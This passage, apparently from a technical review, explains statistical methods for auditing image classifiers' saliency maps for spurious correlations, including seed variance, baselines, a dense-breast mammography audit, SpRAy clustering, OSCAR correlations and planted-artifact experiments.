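Another comparison used a larger transformer and 2,882 pairs, apparently with one network per training method. With the second saliency method, the background shares were 68.0% and 68.7%. The p-value was about 10<sup>−66</sup>, but a new seed could easily change the share by more than 0.7 points.

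If an auditor trains *K* networks and measures each on the same *n* images, the standard error of the mean score is roughly

$$SE \approx \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{image}}^2}{n}}$$

In the main bird experiment, the background share had a standard deviation of about 0.11 across images. With 2,882 images, variation between images contributes a standard error of 0.002. If the standard deviation across seeds were 0.02, variation between seeds would contribute 0.012 with three networks, and more images would not reduce it.

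The size of the seed term depends on what one measures. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports that networks that differ only in their seed can have equal accuracy on ordinary test data and still behave differently on stress tests. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports that seeds that did well on one test set did no better than average on another, so most of the variation in accuracy came from the limited size of the test set. The two results are compatible, since networks can be equally accurate on familiar images while relying on different features. An audit for spurious correlations examines those features, so the seed may matter to its results.

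Individual maps vary between training runs. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020), Arun, Gaw and colleagues trained the same architecture twice to detect collapsed lungs. The mean structural similarity between the two networks' maps ranged from 0.18 to 0.64, depending on the saliency method. Statistics over a whole dataset may be steadier. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) found that correlations computed from many maps stayed highly stable across seeds on two architectures.

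*DualMiT-Net* (2026), a paper on outlining breast masses, reports the two kinds of uncertainty separately, giving intervals over test images and the standard deviation over three seeds. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) recommends bootstrapping the test data for every seed and pooling the results into one interval. Pooling doesn't make up for having few seeds. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) found that data sampling and the choice of training settings also affect results markedly, so even many seeds cover only part of the uncertainty about a training method.

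### What a score has to beat

The simplest baseline is a uniform map, which has an area-corrected share of 1. In the pointing game, a randomly placed point hits the object with a probability equal to the fraction of the image that the object covers.

Beating this baseline is often easy, because photographers tend to put the object in the middle. *CAMERAS* (2021) reports that always choosing the centre of the image in the pointing game hits the object 69.6% of the time on PASCAL VOC, but only 27.8% on COCO, which has more cluttered scenes. A saliency method that scores 70% on PASCAL VOC is therefore barely better than always choosing the centre, which requires no information from the model or the image's content.

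Abnormalities in medical images have typical locations too. Arun and colleagues averaged all the masks from their training and validation images and used the result as the map for every test image. They scored maps by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every pixel on the abnormality ranks above every other pixel. For collapsed lungs, the average mask scored 0.142, and only one of eight saliency methods, XRAI, did significantly better, at 0.224. For pneumonia, the average mask scored 0.465, and again only XRAI beat it, at 0.519.

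A map computed from the image alone, such as the output of an edge detector, shows how much of a location score comes from the object being visually prominent. A network with random weights provides another baseline, which also includes the effects of the architecture and the saliency method. It shows what location score the method reaches when the model has learned nothing, whereas the weight-randomisation check described earlier tests whether individual maps change when the weights do.

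Untrained networks can score surprisingly well. Cao and Wu (2021), in *A Random CNN Sees Objects*, added up all the feature maps in the last layer of ResNet-50 and drew a box around the cells with above-average values. They counted a box as correct if its IoU with the true box was at least 50%. On ImageNet, the trained network was correct for 51.9% of the images and untrained networks for 48.2%. With class activation maps, which also use the weights of the final layer, the figures were 52.9% and 33.8%. The trained network scored nearly the same with both methods, but its lead over untrained networks was 3.7 percentage points with the first and 19.1 with the second.

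Cao and Wu suggest that backgrounds have less texture than objects, so ReLU sets more of the background's activations to zero. Untrained networks with fewer layers, or with some other functions in place of ReLU, did worse, as expected if they are right. But untrained networks with softplus, a smooth function that never outputs exactly zero, were correct 51.0% of the time, so zeros cannot be the whole explanation.

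The same baselines apply when auditing a classifier for a suspected artifact. A high-contrast ruler might attract saliency even in an untrained network, so only saliency above the untrained network's level suggests the classifier learned to use the ruler.

### A worked case: mammograms of dense breasts

Jaheen (2026) applied most of these precautions in one audit, *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* Dense breast tissue can hide cancers on a mammogram because it looks white, as many cancers do. Jaheen asked whether saliency maps also locate cancers less well in dense breasts. An auditor comparing images with and without a watermark would face the same problems, although Jaheen's audit does not look for a particular artifact.

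The data came from CBIS-DDSM, a public collection of digitised film mammograms on which radiologists had outlined the lesions. The main analysis used 1,345 images with a malignant lesion, from 751 patients. Of these images, 632 showed dense breasts and 713 did not. Jaheen trained three convolutional architectures (ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B3 and ConvNeXt-T) to distinguish malignant from benign lesions. Jaheen trained each one five times on different subsets of the patients, so that every image could be tested on a network that had not been trained on that patient's images.

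The saliency methods were Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and occlusion. Occlusion here meant blurring one 12.5 mm window at a time and recording how far the malignancy logit fell. Jaheen kept only positive saliency inside the breast. The pointing game counted a hit if the saliency peak lay within 5 mm of the lesion. The chance level was the area of that zone divided by the area of the breast.

The second score, the energy lift, is the base-2 logarithm of the inside-to-outside ratio, with a small correction. If a lesion covers a fraction *π* of the breast and has a share *E* of the saliency, then

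$$\lambda_E = \log_2\frac{E'/\pi}{(1-E')/(1-\pi)}, \qquad E' = \frac{E+0.01\pi}{1.01}$$

The correction mixes in 1% of a uniform map, which keeps the score finite when the lesion has no saliency. The median lesion covered 1.3% of the breast. If a lesion of that size had 5% of the saliency, *E′* would be 0.0496 and the energy lift about 2 bits, meaning about four times as much saliency per pixel on the lesion as elsewhere. A uniform map scores 0 regardless of lesion size. The highest possible score still rises as lesions get smaller, so Jaheen also adjusted for lesion area.

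Before any adjustment, Grad-CAM peaks hit 44% of the lesions in dense breasts and 58% of those in non-dense breasts. A difference in chance hit rates does not explain this gap, because a random point would have hit slightly more often in dense breasts. The next table gives the gaps as dense minus non-dense, with 95% intervals. Negative values mean worse maps in dense breasts.

| Score | Method | Crude gap | Gap adjusted for case mix |
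|---|---|---|---|
| Energy lift (bits) | Grad-CAM | −0.86 (−1.23 to −0.51) | −0.15 (−0.53 to 0.23) |
| | Integrated gradients | −0.62 (−0.80 to −0.45) | +0.10 (−0.14 to 0.35) |
| | Occlusion | −1.27 (−1.72 to −0.84) | −0.56 (−1.00 to −0.12) |
| Hits per 100 cancers | Grad-CAM | −14.1 (−19.3 to −9.2) | −7.6 (−12.4 to −2.0) |
| | Integrated gradients | −10.4 (−14.9 to −5.9) | −3.7 (−8.5 to 1.3) |
| | Occlusion | −12.7 (−17.4 to −8.1) | −6.8 (−11.3 to −1.9) |

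The adjusted gaps come from a regression that compares images with similar lesion types, lesion and breast areas, camera angles and other features. Lesion type mattered most. Calcifications, which are clusters of tiny calcium specks, made up 58.7% of the lesions in dense breasts and 31.8% in the others. Their energy lift was 1.81 bits lower than for solid masses. The difference in lesion mix alone would therefore produce a gap of about 1.81 × 0.269 = 0.49 bits, even if the maps were equally good in both groups for each lesion type.

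Whether to adjust for lesion type depends on why the groups differ. If dense tissue hides masses, so that radiologists find mostly calcifications, then density causes the different mix of lesions, and adjusting for it removes part of the effect the audit is meant to measure. Jaheen therefore also fitted a model with only the factors that density cannot have caused, such as breast area and camera angle. In this model, the Grad-CAM gap was still −0.51 bits (−0.90 to −0.12).

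Of the adjusted energy-lift gaps in the table, only the one for occlusion was significant after the Holm correction (*p* = 0.040), and that result is fragile. The gap was −1.19 bits for EfficientNet but only −0.07 for ResNet-50. The regression also used the same effects of lesion type and the other factors for all three saliency methods, although a model with separate effects for each method fit clearly better in a statistical test. When Jaheen used separate effects, the occlusion gap shrank to −0.24 bits (−0.71 to 0.23).

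Variation between seeds is another reason for caution. Jaheen used one seed for most of the results and added two more for Grad-CAM. The adjusted Grad-CAM gap was −0.15 bits, but its standard deviation between seeds was 0.19 bits, which is larger than the gap itself and as large as the standard deviation between architectures.

For the image-only baseline, Jaheen subtracted a heavily blurred copy of each mammogram from a slightly blurred one, which leaves small spots that stand out from their surroundings. This map scored 0.44 bits lower in dense breasts, so the lesions there are less conspicuous in the images themselves. The crude gaps for all three saliency methods were larger than the baseline's, but after the Holm correction the difference was significant only for occlusion.

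Networks with random weights had no density gap, either with Grad-CAM or with integrated gradients on ResNet-50, but the image-only map did. Part of the trained networks' gap may therefore reflect how visible the lesions are. Comparing the trained networks only with random ones would have made the whole gap look like a result of learning.

A worse location score in dense breasts could mean that the maps misrepresent the classifier or that the classifier uses the lesion less. Jaheen tested these possibilities separately, checking the maps' faithfulness to the classifier by replacing 1% to 20% of the breast's pixels with values interpolated from their neighbours. In 94% to 99% of the images, replacing the most salient pixels first lowered the malignancy score more than replacing the least salient first. After adjustment, faithfulness did not differ significantly between dense and non-dense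 breasts.

To test reliance on the lesion, Jaheen filled in the lesion and the 5 mm around it from the surrounding tissue and measured the drop in the malignancy score. From this drop, the audit subtracted the average drop for up to five regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast:

$$\text{LSR} = \Delta_{\text{lesion}} - \overline{\Delta}_{\text{other regions}}$$

This lesion-specific reliance was 0.34 logits lower in dense breasts (0.16 to 0.52), and still 0.24 lower (0.02 to 0.46) after adjustment. The classifiers were also less accurate there, with an AUC of 0.755 compared with 0.820. Because they depended less on the cancer in dense breasts, some of the poorer location scores probably reflect how the classifiers actually behaved. The test does not identify what they used instead.

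## Finding recurring artifacts without object masks

A low object share doesn't show what a classifier uses in place of the object, and measuring it requires a mask for every image. Researchers have therefore developed methods that keep more of each saliency map, usually as a coarse grid of values, and look for patterns that recur across a dataset. A source tag that is salient in a fifth of the horse photographs may barely change an average, but it produces many similar maps.

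### Clustering the maps

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) proposed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. SpRAy computes an LRP map for every image of a class and adds up the saliency within each cell of a 20 by 20 grid, giving 400 numbers per image. It then links each map to the few most similar maps and searches for groups with many links inside them and few to other maps.

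The search uses the matrix *L* = *D* − *W*, where *W* has a 1 for every linked pair of maps and *D* holds each map's number of links on its diagonal. The number of zero eigenvalues of *L* equals the number of groups with no links between them. Suppose that three maps highlight a horse, three highlight a source tag, and every map has links only to the other two in its group. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3. If a single link joins the two groups, they become 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. Only one is now exactly zero, but the jump after 0.44, called an eigengap, still indicates two groups. (Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised version of *L* with the same property.)

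A person then inspects some images and maps from each group. A t-SNE plot, which places similar maps close together in two dimensions, makes this easier. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extends SpRAy to larger datasets by making such plots from the eigenvectors SpRAy computes.

SpRAy found four groups of horse maps for the Fisher vector classifier that recognised many horses by a source tag. One group highlighted the horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and other riding scenery. The other two highlighted the source tag, one in landscape photographs and one in portrait photographs. Clustering the photographs themselves did not separate out the tag. The deep network's maps formed a single group, so the pattern was specific to the Fisher vector classifier.

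SpRAy also uncovered an unsuspected artifact. The deep network needed square inputs, so Lapuschkin and colleagues had padded each photograph by repeating its border pixels. In aeroplane photographs this padding is mostly plain blue, and one group of aeroplane maps highlighted the top and bottom borders. The researchers had missed this when they looked through maps for all 20 classes by hand. The ratio of saliency outside the box to saliency inside it was low for aeroplanes, so it had not revealed the artifact either. When the researchers changed the padding, the network's aeroplane score fell, and padding with random noise lowered it most.

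An auditor can also use the eigenvalues to decide which classes to inspect first. A small second eigenvalue suggests that a class has at least two nearly separate groups, and by this measure horses ranked first and boats second for the Fisher vector classifier. The classifier also relied on plain sky in the upper half of aeroplane photographs, but this was much less apparent in the eigenvalues than in the t-SNE plot.

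### How well clustering recovers a known artifact

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested whether SpRAy could identify which images contain a known spurious feature. They made nine datasets from three image collections and a set of synthetic squares, and trained a ResNet-18 on each. Eight of the datasets had only 800 training images, including eight in each group that broke the correlation. They tried maps from several layers, four clustering algorithms, and sorting by hand.

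SpRAy produced usable labels for five of the nine datasets. It failed on both datasets where the label was blond hair and the spurious feature was gender, which shows up in many places, such as the chin, eyebrows and make-up. It also failed on one of the two datasets with a watermark of varying opacity, and on one of the two where tissue images from different hospitals had different colour casts.

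Some of the successes took extensive tuning, and Delzer and Bender doubt that someone who didn't already know about the artifact could have repeated them. That is a serious weakness in a method meant for discovery. But a group of eight images is much harder to find than the horse tag, which was far more common.

SpRAy's group labels were also less useful than the true ones. On microscope images of ovarian follicles, the network relied partly on the follicle's size, which is not a valid criterion for its stage of growth. Retraining the last layer on equal numbers of images from each group raised the average accuracy across groups from 72.5% to 82.7% with true labels, but only to 76.1% with SpRAy's.

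### Comparing the audited model with two others

With SpRAy, a person must judge whether a cluster shows an artifact. An auditor who suspects a particular feature and has labels for it can instead compare the classifier's maps with those of a network known to use that feature. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* introduces one such method, OSCAR.

Suppose that the audited network predicts blond hair and may rely on gender. The auditor trains two more networks on images in which hair colour and gender are roughly uncorrelated. The reference network predicts hair colour, and the attribute network predicts gender. The auditor then makes saliency maps for all three networks on the same test images and processes them as follows:

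1. Divide each image into regions. These can be grid cells, irregular patches that follow the average edges in the test images or, for brain scans, the regions of an anatomical atlas.
2. Compute the mean saliency of each region and rank the regions within the image, with 1 for the most salient.
3. Take the median rank of each region over the whole test set, which gives one profile per network.

The profiles contain only ranks, so adding a constant to a map or rescaling it does not change them. This avoids the problem that entropy and object share have with offsets.

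Let *r*<sub>TA</sub> be the correlation between the profiles of the audited network (T) and the attribute network (A). This is OSCAR's pairwise correlation. It can be high for a harmless reason, for example because all networks favour the middle of a portrait. The partial correlation corrects for this by predicting both profiles from that of the reference network (B) with linear regression, and correlating what is left over. The deviation-based correlation does the same but removes the reference only from the audited network's profile. In terms of pairwise correlations, the two are

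$$r_{\text{partial}} = \frac{r_{TA}-r_{TB}\,r_{AB}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{TB}^2)(1-r_{AB}^2)}}, \qquad r_{\text{dev}} = \frac{r_{TA}-r_{TB}\,r_{AB}}{\sqrt{1-r_{TB}^2}}$$

If *r*<sub>TB</sub> and *r*<sub>AB</sub> are both 0.8 and *r*<sub>TA</sub> is 0.64, the partial correlation and the deviation-based correlation are both 0, because the reference network accounts for all the similarity. If *r*<sub>TA</sub> is 0.9 instead, they are 0.72 and 0.43, respectively.

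Serianni and colleagues' heatmap score also compares the maps for a label with those for a suspected attribute, but it has no reference network to account for regions that a sound classifier would use too.

A permutation test estimates whether a correlation could be due to chance. It shuffles the regions of a profile 10,000 times and counts how often the shuffled correlation is at least as strong as the real one. The resulting p-values are probably too small, because shuffling treats the regions as independent when neighbouring regions have nearly the same saliency. This similarity arises because the final Grad-CAM map of a ResNet50 has only 49 cells and is enlarged to the size of the image. A separate bootstrap over test images gives confidence intervals, but these reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of images.

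The paper tests OSCAR on networks trained on data with very strong correlations. For the portraits (CelebA) and chest X-rays (CheXpert), only 50 of the 10,000 training images broke the correlation. For the brain scans (ADNI), 29 of 1,347 did. The table gives the partial correlations, with ranges over the different ways of dividing the image.

| Dataset | Label | Attribute | ResNet50 | InceptionV3 |
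|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Blond hair | Gender | 0.96–0.97 | 0.85–0.86 |
| CheXpert | Fluid around the lungs | Sex | 0.90–0.92 | 0.76–0.80 |
| ADNI | Alzheimer's disease | Sex | 0.89 | not tested |

A useful measure must be low when a network's bias is weak, as well as high when it is strong. The researchers therefore raised, in steps, the proportion of training images that broke the correlation, up to 40%. Worst-group accuracy rose and the partial correlation fell, to below zero on CelebA and towards zero on CheXpert. The pairwise correlation hardly changed on CheXpert, so the reference network is essential there.

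The deviation-based correlation also changed little on CheXpert. The paper suggests that the signs of sex in a chest X-ray may be too diffuse for this measure, but the formulas above offer a simpler explanation. The deviation-based correlation equals the partial correlation multiplied by $\sqrt{1-r_{AB}^2}$, a factor that does not depend on the audited network. If the other two networks stay the same, the two measures rise and fall in proportion, and the deviation-based one is smaller.

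OSCAR also distinguished networks that linear probing, a common alternative, could not. A linear classifier predicted gender from the internal features of the most biased CelebA ResNet50 and the balanced one with AUCs of 0.982 and 0.972, respectively. Both networks encoded gender, but their worst-group accuracies and partial correlations were very different.

Standardising the two sets of residuals and multiplying them region by region shows where the similarity comes from. The products add up to the partial correlation multiplied by one less than the number of regions. On CelebA, the products were largest in the lower part of the face, while on CheXpert they were more spread out.

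The researchers used these region scores to reweight the last feature maps of the trained networks. They chose the strength of the reweighting on three quarters of the test images and measured its effect on the rest. For ResNet50 on CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 21% to 75%. When they moved the scores to the wrong places, it stayed at 21% on average, which is good evidence that OSCAR had found regions that mattered. On CheXpert, despite the high partial correlations, worst-group accuracy rose only from 26% to 30% for ResNet50 and fell from 35% to 33% for InceptionV3.

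### Separating several patterns

A median over the test set can hide an artifact that matters in only some images. If a network used beards in some portraits and make-up in others, its profile might show neither clearly. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps each image's ranks and computes the partial correlation within each image.

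Each image gets two sets of region scores. The shortcut scores show where the audited network resembles the attribute network after accounting for the reference. The task scores show where it resembles the reference after accounting for the attribute network. Achara and colleagues set negative scores to zero, join the two sets and look for recurring patterns with non-negative matrix factorisation. The factorisation approximates each image's scores as a weighted sum of eight patterns, so an image can have several. They also tried K-means, which assigns each image to a single pattern.

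The ten images that most strongly expressed one CelebA pattern were 90% male and 80% blond, and the network misclassified nine of them. Achara and colleagues chose to display this pattern because of its high error rate, so it is not typical of the eight. In a fairer test, they estimated each pattern's error rate on half of the test images and used those rates to rank the other half. The top 20% of the ranked images contained substantially more than 20% of the errors for all five datasets and both architectures. An auditor with limited time could start with these images, although a high error rate alone does not show that an artifact caused the errors.

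Achara and colleagues also covered an eighth of each image to check whether the scores identify regions that matter. For a transformer trained on Waterbirds, covering the regions with the highest task scores for the image's pattern lowered accuracy by 18.5 points, compared with 2.6 for random regions. Covering the regions with the highest shortcut scores raised accuracy by 1.1 points.

If the shortcut scores located the artifact, covering the high-scoring regions should also narrow the gap between the best and worst groups. With the pattern-level scores, it did so for only three of the ten combinations of dataset and architecture. This is not surprising on Waterbirds, because most of the background remains visible. Another possible reason is that a region's score is also positive when the audited and attribute networks both rank it *lower* than the reference network would predict, so a high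 score does not always mean that the classifier uses the region.

Achara and colleagues had more success when they weakened the networks' internal features in the shortcut regions and strengthened them in the task regions. With the pattern-level scores, this narrowed the gap in all ten cases, by 0.1 to 12.8 points. Weakening the shortcut regions alone did not work reliably on the tissue and skin images, where the spurious feature was the source of the image.

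### Averaging saliency over named segments

Methods that compare positions work poorly when the artifact moves between images. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, point out that SpRAy would probably split a watermark whose position varies into several clusters. SpRAy had already split the horse tag between two clusters, presumably because resizing landscape and portrait photographs to the same grid moves or distorts the tag differently.

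Hinns and Martens instead group saliency by what a region shows. A segmentation model marks parts of each image that match a list of names, such as "eyes", "mane" or "watermark". For a segment with mask *M* and a saliency map *A*, they compute the mean saliency per pixel:

$$\bar a = \frac{\sum_i M_i A_i}{\sum_i M_i}$$

The method averages the scores within each segment and then takes the absolute value, so positive and negative scores in the same segment cancel out. The results for one image form a Segment Attribution Table, and the method combines these tables across a dataset.

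Ranking segments by mean saliency instead of total saliency favours small segments. If a watermark covers 2% of an image and has 10% of the saliency, its mean is 5 times that of the whole image. A dog that covers 40% and has 60% of the saliency has a mean only 1.5 times that of the image. The watermark ranks first, although the dog has six times as much saliency in total. This helps reveal small artifacts, but a high rank does not show that the artifact matters more than the dog.

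Whether a rare artifact is visible also depends on how images without it are averaged. Hinns and Martens's method can average over only the images that contain a segment, or count the others as zero. In one of their experiments, the average over images that contained the segment was 0.0135 for watermarks and 0.0051 for manes. If only 5% of the images had a watermark, counting the rest as zero would reduce the watermark average to 0.0007.

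To test the method, they trained networks to distinguish horses from zebras and put a watermark in a random corner of some zebra photographs. Once 15% of the zebras in the training set had a watermark, "watermark" ranked clearly among the most salient segments. Accuracy was strongly affected only when the share was much higher. With 25% of the training zebras watermarked, adding watermarks to the test zebras changed accuracy by only 3.6 points. At the highest share, it changed accuracy by 50 points, because the network classified every watermarked image as a zebra and every other image as a horse.

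Hinns and Martens conclude that the tables can reveal reliance on an artifact that does not show up in accuracy. This is plausible because a watermark can raise the zebra score without changing many answers. But the maps might overstate a weak effect, and comparing the zebra scores of the same images with and without the watermark would have shown whether they did. Hinns and Martens also put "watermark" on the list of names themselves, so the experiment does not show that the method would find an artifact nobody had thought of.

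They tested reliance on backgrounds with photographs of six actions, each of which mostly appears in one setting in the training data, such as climbing on rock walls. They compared a network trained on these photographs with one whose training set also included other settings. For climbing, diving and fishing, saliency in the second network's maps was higher on the person and generally lower on rock, water or sea. But "person" ranked first in only one of the six combinations of network and action. The second network's training also included random cropping and flipping, so the change in settings may not explain the whole difference.

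### Retraining on clusters and labelling neurons

ExMap (Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer, 2024) clusters saliency maps much as SpRAy does, but uses the clusters in place of group labels to retrain the classifier to do better on the groups where it performs worst. This saves the work of interpreting the clusters, but the auditor may never learn what the artifact was.

In *Salient ImageNet* (2021), Singla and Feizi started from neurons instead of maps, selecting the five in a network's second-to-last layer that mattered most for each of 232 ImageNet classes. People looked at the images that activated each neuron most strongly, with the active areas highlighted, and judged whether the neuron responded to the object or to something that accompanies it. The neuron's activation then marks the same feature in other images, so a few judgements yield masks for many photographs. These masks can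 also be used to measure sensitivity to noise in the background. The judgements apply to one network's neurons, and a different classifier may rely on features that none of those neurons represents.

### What each method needs and misses

The next table compares what the methods require and how they cope with an artifact that appears in different places.

| Method | What it needs besides saliency maps | Human work | Artifact that moves |
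|---|---|---|---|
| SpRAy | nothing | inspect the clusters | may split into several clusters |
| OSCAR | attribute labels and two extra networks | interpret the region scores | may disappear in the median ranks |
| Image-level extension of OSCAR | attribute labels and two extra networks | inspect the patterns | may split into several patterns |
| Segment Attribution Tables | a segmentation model | choose names and check the segments | stays together if the model finds it |
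| ExMap | retraining | none required | may split into several clusters |
| Salient ImageNet | access to neurons | judge each neuron | stays together if one neuron responds to it |

SpRAy and the neuron judgements are better starting points for finding an artifact that nobody suspects, because OSCAR and its extension can only test an attribute that somebody has already labelled. OSCAR and its extension are more useful afterwards, for checking whether a suspected attribute matters and roughly where.

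Artifacts that cover the whole image are hard to detect with most of these methods. If a colour tint from a particular camera raised the saliency of every region equally, the order of the regions would stay the same and OSCAR would not detect the tint. Segment Attribution Tables have no segment for a tint, because it covers the object as well as the background.

Clustering can still work with saliency scores from a hidden layer, where separate channels may respond to colour and shape even when both occupy the same pixels. Delzer and Bender used hidden layers and obtained labels for one of the two datasets with hospital colour casts, and for both versions of the synthetic squares, where the artifact was background brightness. But scores from deep layers make poor overlays, so the auditor has to compare the images in a cluster to work out what it means.

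## Testing the statistics on models with a planted artifact

On ordinary photographs, nobody knows for certain which features a classifier uses, so a saliency statistic can be wrong without anyone noticing. A planted artifact removes much of this uncertainty. Experimenters add a mark to the training images of one class, train one network on those images and another on unmarked ones, and check that only the first network's predictions depend on the mark. They then compute saliency maps for both networks on test images with and without the mark, and a useful statistic should differ between the two networks.

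The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives a small example with a training set of cats and automobiles, in which every automobile image has a white square of 5 by 5 pixels in the top-left corner. For the network trained on this set, the pixel-level saliency map peaked on the square in 96% of the test images with the square, and Grad-CAM peaked there in all of them. On images without the square, the pixel-level map peaked in that corner 56% of the time and Grad-CAM 92%. For a network trained on images without the square, the maps rarely peaked there. A peak in an empty corner can be correct, because a network may learn that a missing square means "cat".

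### The spurious score

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, measure each model's reliance on the artifact with a spurious score. They take images that the model does not assign to class *j*, add the artifact that accompanied class *j* in training, and compute the fraction that switch to *j*:

$$SC_j = P\big(\hat y(x_{\text{marked}}) = j \;\big|\; \hat y(x) \neq j\big)$$

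Suppose a model assigns 100 unmarked hand X-rays to age groups other than "pre-puberty". If adding a hospital tag changes 90 of those predictions to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.90. Adebayo and colleagues called a model "spurious" if its score was above 0.85, and "normal" if its score was below 0.1 for every class and every artifact they tested. Their experiments therefore leave out models that rely only partly on an artifact.

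A high score shows that the artifact can override the rest of the image, but the model may still use the rest. A model with five classes, only one of which has the artifact, still has to use the anatomy to separate the other four.

### Detection, concern and false alarms

Adebayo and colleagues trained a small convolutional network and a ResNet-50 on three datasets, repeating the training with five random seeds. The models sorted hand X-rays (12,282 for training) into five stages of bone development, knee X-rays (5,778) into five grades of arthritis, and photographs of dogs into ten breeds. The planted artifacts were a small hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes, and a blur applied to the background.

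The tests covered plain gradients, integrated gradients, Guided Backprop and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over 50 noisy copies of the image. They compared maps by structural similarity, with 0.2 to 0.4 counted as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. Three measures are based on these similarity scores.

- The known-signal measure (K-SSD) compares the spurious model's map for a marked image with an ideal map that highlights only the artifact. A high value means that the method finds the artifact.
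- The cause-for-concern measure (CCM) compares the two models' maps for the same unmarked image. If it is high, somebody who sees only unmarked images gets no warning.
- The false alarm measure (FAM) compares the two models' maps for the same marked image. If it is high, the normal model looks as suspicious as the spurious one. A variant, FAM-GT, compares the normal model's map with the ideal map.

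K-SSD and FAM-GT are most informative when compared with each other, because both measure similarity to a map that marks only the artifact. The next table gives both for the hospital tag.

| Method | Hand, model relies on tag | Hand, model does not | Knee, relies | Knee, does not | Dogs, relies | Dogs, does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
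| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

All four methods highlighted the tag whether or not the model relied on it. On the dog photographs, plain gradients scored higher for the model that did not use the tag. An auditor with a single model and a similarity of 0.76 could not tell whether that model relied on the tag. Guided Backprop had the highest similarity in every column, including the three where a high value is a false alarm, which fits its failure in the weight-randomisation check.

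Structural similarity also measures this indirectly. It averages over small windows across the whole image, and most of those windows lie outside a small tag, so the score depends heavily on how blank the rest of the map is. The tag's area-corrected share would have been a more direct test.

The methods did much worse on the blurred backgrounds, where K-SSD was between 0.13 and 0.35 for every method and dataset. In every case the two models' maps resembled each other more than the spurious model's map resembled the ideal one.

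Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps of unmarked images do not reveal reliance on an unknown artifact. Their numbers alone do not quite establish this. In the tag experiments, Guided Backprop had a CCM of 0.64 to 0.75, but three other methods had 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak similarity by the paper's own scale, so the maps of the two models did differ. However, Arun and colleagues found that maps also differ between training runs on the same data. A comparison between two normal models would have shown how much of the difference came from the tag. An auditor usually has no normal model to compare with anyway, and would have no reason to attribute a difference to a tag that isn't in the picture.

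### Checking a suspicion is easier than making a discovery

An auditor who suspects the hospital tag can collect X-rays that have it and compute saliency maps for the class it accompanies. Adebayo and colleagues recommend this, and it can work when the artifact is visible. Without that suspicion, the auditor has to come across X-rays with the tag, compute maps for that class, and recognise the tag as a problem.

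Two other kinds of explanation had the same limitation. One is TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which starts from example images of a concept the user chooses. It finds the direction in a hidden layer that separates these images from others, then measures how the class score changes along that direction. When Adebayo and colleagues tested for the artifacts, TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes but not the blur. When they tested only anatomical concepts, such as the wrist, they found no sign of a problem in the scores. TCAV raised fewer false alarms than the saliency maps.

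Influence functions estimate how much each training image affected the model's loss on a given test image. When the test image had the artifact, more of the top-ranked training images had it too. A common quality check for these rankings is the share of top-ranked images that belong to the test image's class. That share rose when the model relied on the artifact, so someone unaware of the artifact could take the increase as a good sign.

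Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers. About half had trained a machine learning model. One group knew the models might use spurious signals, and the other ("blinded") did not. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Normal model, blinded | Spurious model, blinded | Normal model, warned | Spurious model, warned |
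|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only the people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the spurious model. People who saw only predictions gave both models a 4. With SmoothGrad maps, the median rating for the spurious model was 3, one point lower than for the other model, even without a warning. But a 3 means undecided, so a hospital that needed a clear "no" before withdrawing a model would not have got one. The warning did not change the SmoothGrad medians, so knowing that artifacts are possible did not make the maps easier to read.

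*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) had also found users uncertain. It placed all the birds in front of sky and all the dogs in front of a bamboo forest. Participants' recommendations for the resulting model ranged more widely than those for other models.

### Forcing the model to use the artifact

In the bird-and-dog experiment, a map counts as ideal if all its saliency lies on the background. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, trained a model on the same data and found that it was highly accurate on the animals alone, on the backgrounds alone and on both together. A map that highlighted the dog might therefore have been correct. Cutting out the dog doesn't show whether the model relies on it, because the hole still has the dog's shape.

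They solve this by making the original content useless for predicting the label. They take photographs of two similar bird species, keep each label with probability *r* and flip it otherwise. With *r* = 0.5, the labels are random and no feature of the bird predicts them. They then add an artifact to every image whose new label is positive. A model that ignores the artifact has an expected accuracy of at most 50%. With 200 test images, the probability that such a model gets 95% or more right is about 10<sup>−44</sup>.

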